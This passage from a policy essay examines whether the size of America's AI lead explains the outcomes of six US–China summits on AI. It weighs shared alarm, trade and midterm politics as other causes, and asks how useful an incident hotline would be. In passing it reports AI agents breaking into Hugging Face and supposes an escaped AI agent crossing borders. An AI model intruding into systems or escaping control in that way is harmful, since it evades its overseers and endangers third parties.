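| Lima, November 2024 | 4–7 months | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | How to check |
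| South Korea, autumn 2025 | About 7 months | No known agreement | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | About 8 months | None published | |
| Washington, September 2026 | About 6 months | A dialogue and an incident channel | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | 6–9 months | Humans involved in military decisions, by the American account | Which decisions, and how to check |

If we count Lima, Washington and Shenzhen as successes and the other three meetings as failures, the American lead averaged 6.3 months at the successes and 9.3 months at the failures, using the midpoint of each range. We would expect the reverse if Anthropic's argument were right.

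It is also very weak evidence. There are 20 ways to place three successes among six meetings, and two of them link success to small leads at least as strongly as the actual order does, so a pattern this strong would appear by chance 10 percent of the time. Even the strongest possible pattern, with the successes at the three smallest leads, would appear by chance 5 percent of the time.

The result also depends on what counts as a success. The Geneva meeting produced no agreement, but it was devoted to AI, and the two governments are not known to have held another such meeting since. If Geneva counts as a success, the average lead is 8 months at the successes and 7.5 at the failures, and the pattern disappears. Starting the record in November 2023, when Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, would add another success when the lead was probably close to a year.

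The meetings are also not independent of one another. The same two presidents attended the last four, and officials at Shenzhen were building on what had been agreed in Washington. Biden's two meetings differ from Trump's in many ways besides the size of the lead. None of the meetings took place when the lead was 18 or 24 months, and Anthropic's argument most needs testing at leads of that size.

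If a lead affects leaders through what they believe about it, Epoch's or CAISI's estimates of the lead in months may be the wrong thing to compare. Trump was as sure of a large American lead in January 2026 as he was in September. His government reached no agreement with China on AI in May, but agreed on a channel in September and an understanding on military decisions in November, so his unchanged belief can't explain why the results changed.

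### Alarm, trade and elections

Shared alarm fits the timing of the talks better than the size of the American lead does. Between the Beijing and Washington summits, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Xi warned publicly about losing control of AI, and the heads of several American companies asked for a slowdown. The September channel also deals with AI acting on its own in other people's systems, which is what had caused the alarm. But the world already knew about Mythos in May, and the presidents published nothing on AI then. Governments may respond to alarm only after some time has passed or an accident has happened.

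Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War hotline, which has a similar history. Washington and Moscow set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. The United States was well ahead in nuclear weapons both before and after the crisis, so the fear of war explains the hotline better than the American lead does.

Good trade relations probably make talks on AI easier to hold without determining their results. Trade talks gave the negotiators a place to meet, and in September the AI arrangements were part of a package with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side. But the trade deals of 2025 and May 2026 came with no published agreement on AI, and in Shenzhen Bessent announced an understanding on AI but, according to AsiaOne, no specific results on trade. The September package is therefore weak evidence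 that one country made trade concessions in return for the AI arrangements.

New capabilities could encourage talks by causing alarm or by giving China more to offer. Kimi K3 came out two months before the Washington summit. Washington has little use for warnings from a country whose AI is too weak to cause trouble, but they become more useful once that country's models can complete an attack on a company network. Berkowitz sees the September agreement as an acknowledgement that the two countries are serious competitors. If that was part of the motive, China's progress helped bring about the channel, which would have seemed less necessary if the American lead had been much larger.

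Domestic politics may explain the change in Trump's language. He wanted no new guardrails in September, despite public support for a slowdown, but accepted minimum ones in November, just after the midterm elections. The American lead was about the same both times. In Lima, Biden had two months left in office and could no longer lose an election over a concession to China.

Six meetings are too few to separate these explanations, because they overlap so much. An accident can cause alarm, shift public opinion and demonstrate a new capability at once. We would need cases where one factor changed and the others didn't, such as a sudden jump in the American lead in a year when little else happened.

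### What a reluctant leader will accept

Nothing the two governments have agreed slows American companies or gives China anything it could use to build a better model. Under the agreements on nuclear and military decisions, each side keeps doing what its generals presumably want to do anyway. Bessent himself said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and evidently saw no conflict between the two positions.

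An incident channel could still be valuable, because a prompt warning might stop Beijing from mistaking an escaped American AI agent for a deliberate attack. The two governments wouldn't need to trust each other in general for this to work, but someone would have to answer the call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and Beijing declined.

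The leader also has a reason to hesitate before using such a channel, since a useful warning can reveal something about its unreleased models. Washington may therefore find the channel easier to set up than to use. The leader's models are the first to reach each new level of ability, so the leader will often be the first to have a new kind of accident. A larger lead would make the warnings more one-sided.

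Tighter chip controls did not prevent this sort of cooperation. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced its latest limits on China's access to advanced chips. Xi still met Trump, and they reached their understanding. That counts somewhat against Jeffrey Ding's view that the controls undermine cooperation. But Ding was most worried about agreements that rely on checks built into chips, and neither government has yet proposed to check anything the other does.

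Trump's reluctance has blocked limits on the speed of development, shared rules for private companies and joint research. Exchanging test methods has better prospects. Bessent wants it, but the most useful tests are also among the most sensitive, so the leader would have to give up something in a real exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If their officials have defined what counts as an incident by then, that will at least show that they have worked on the channel since September.
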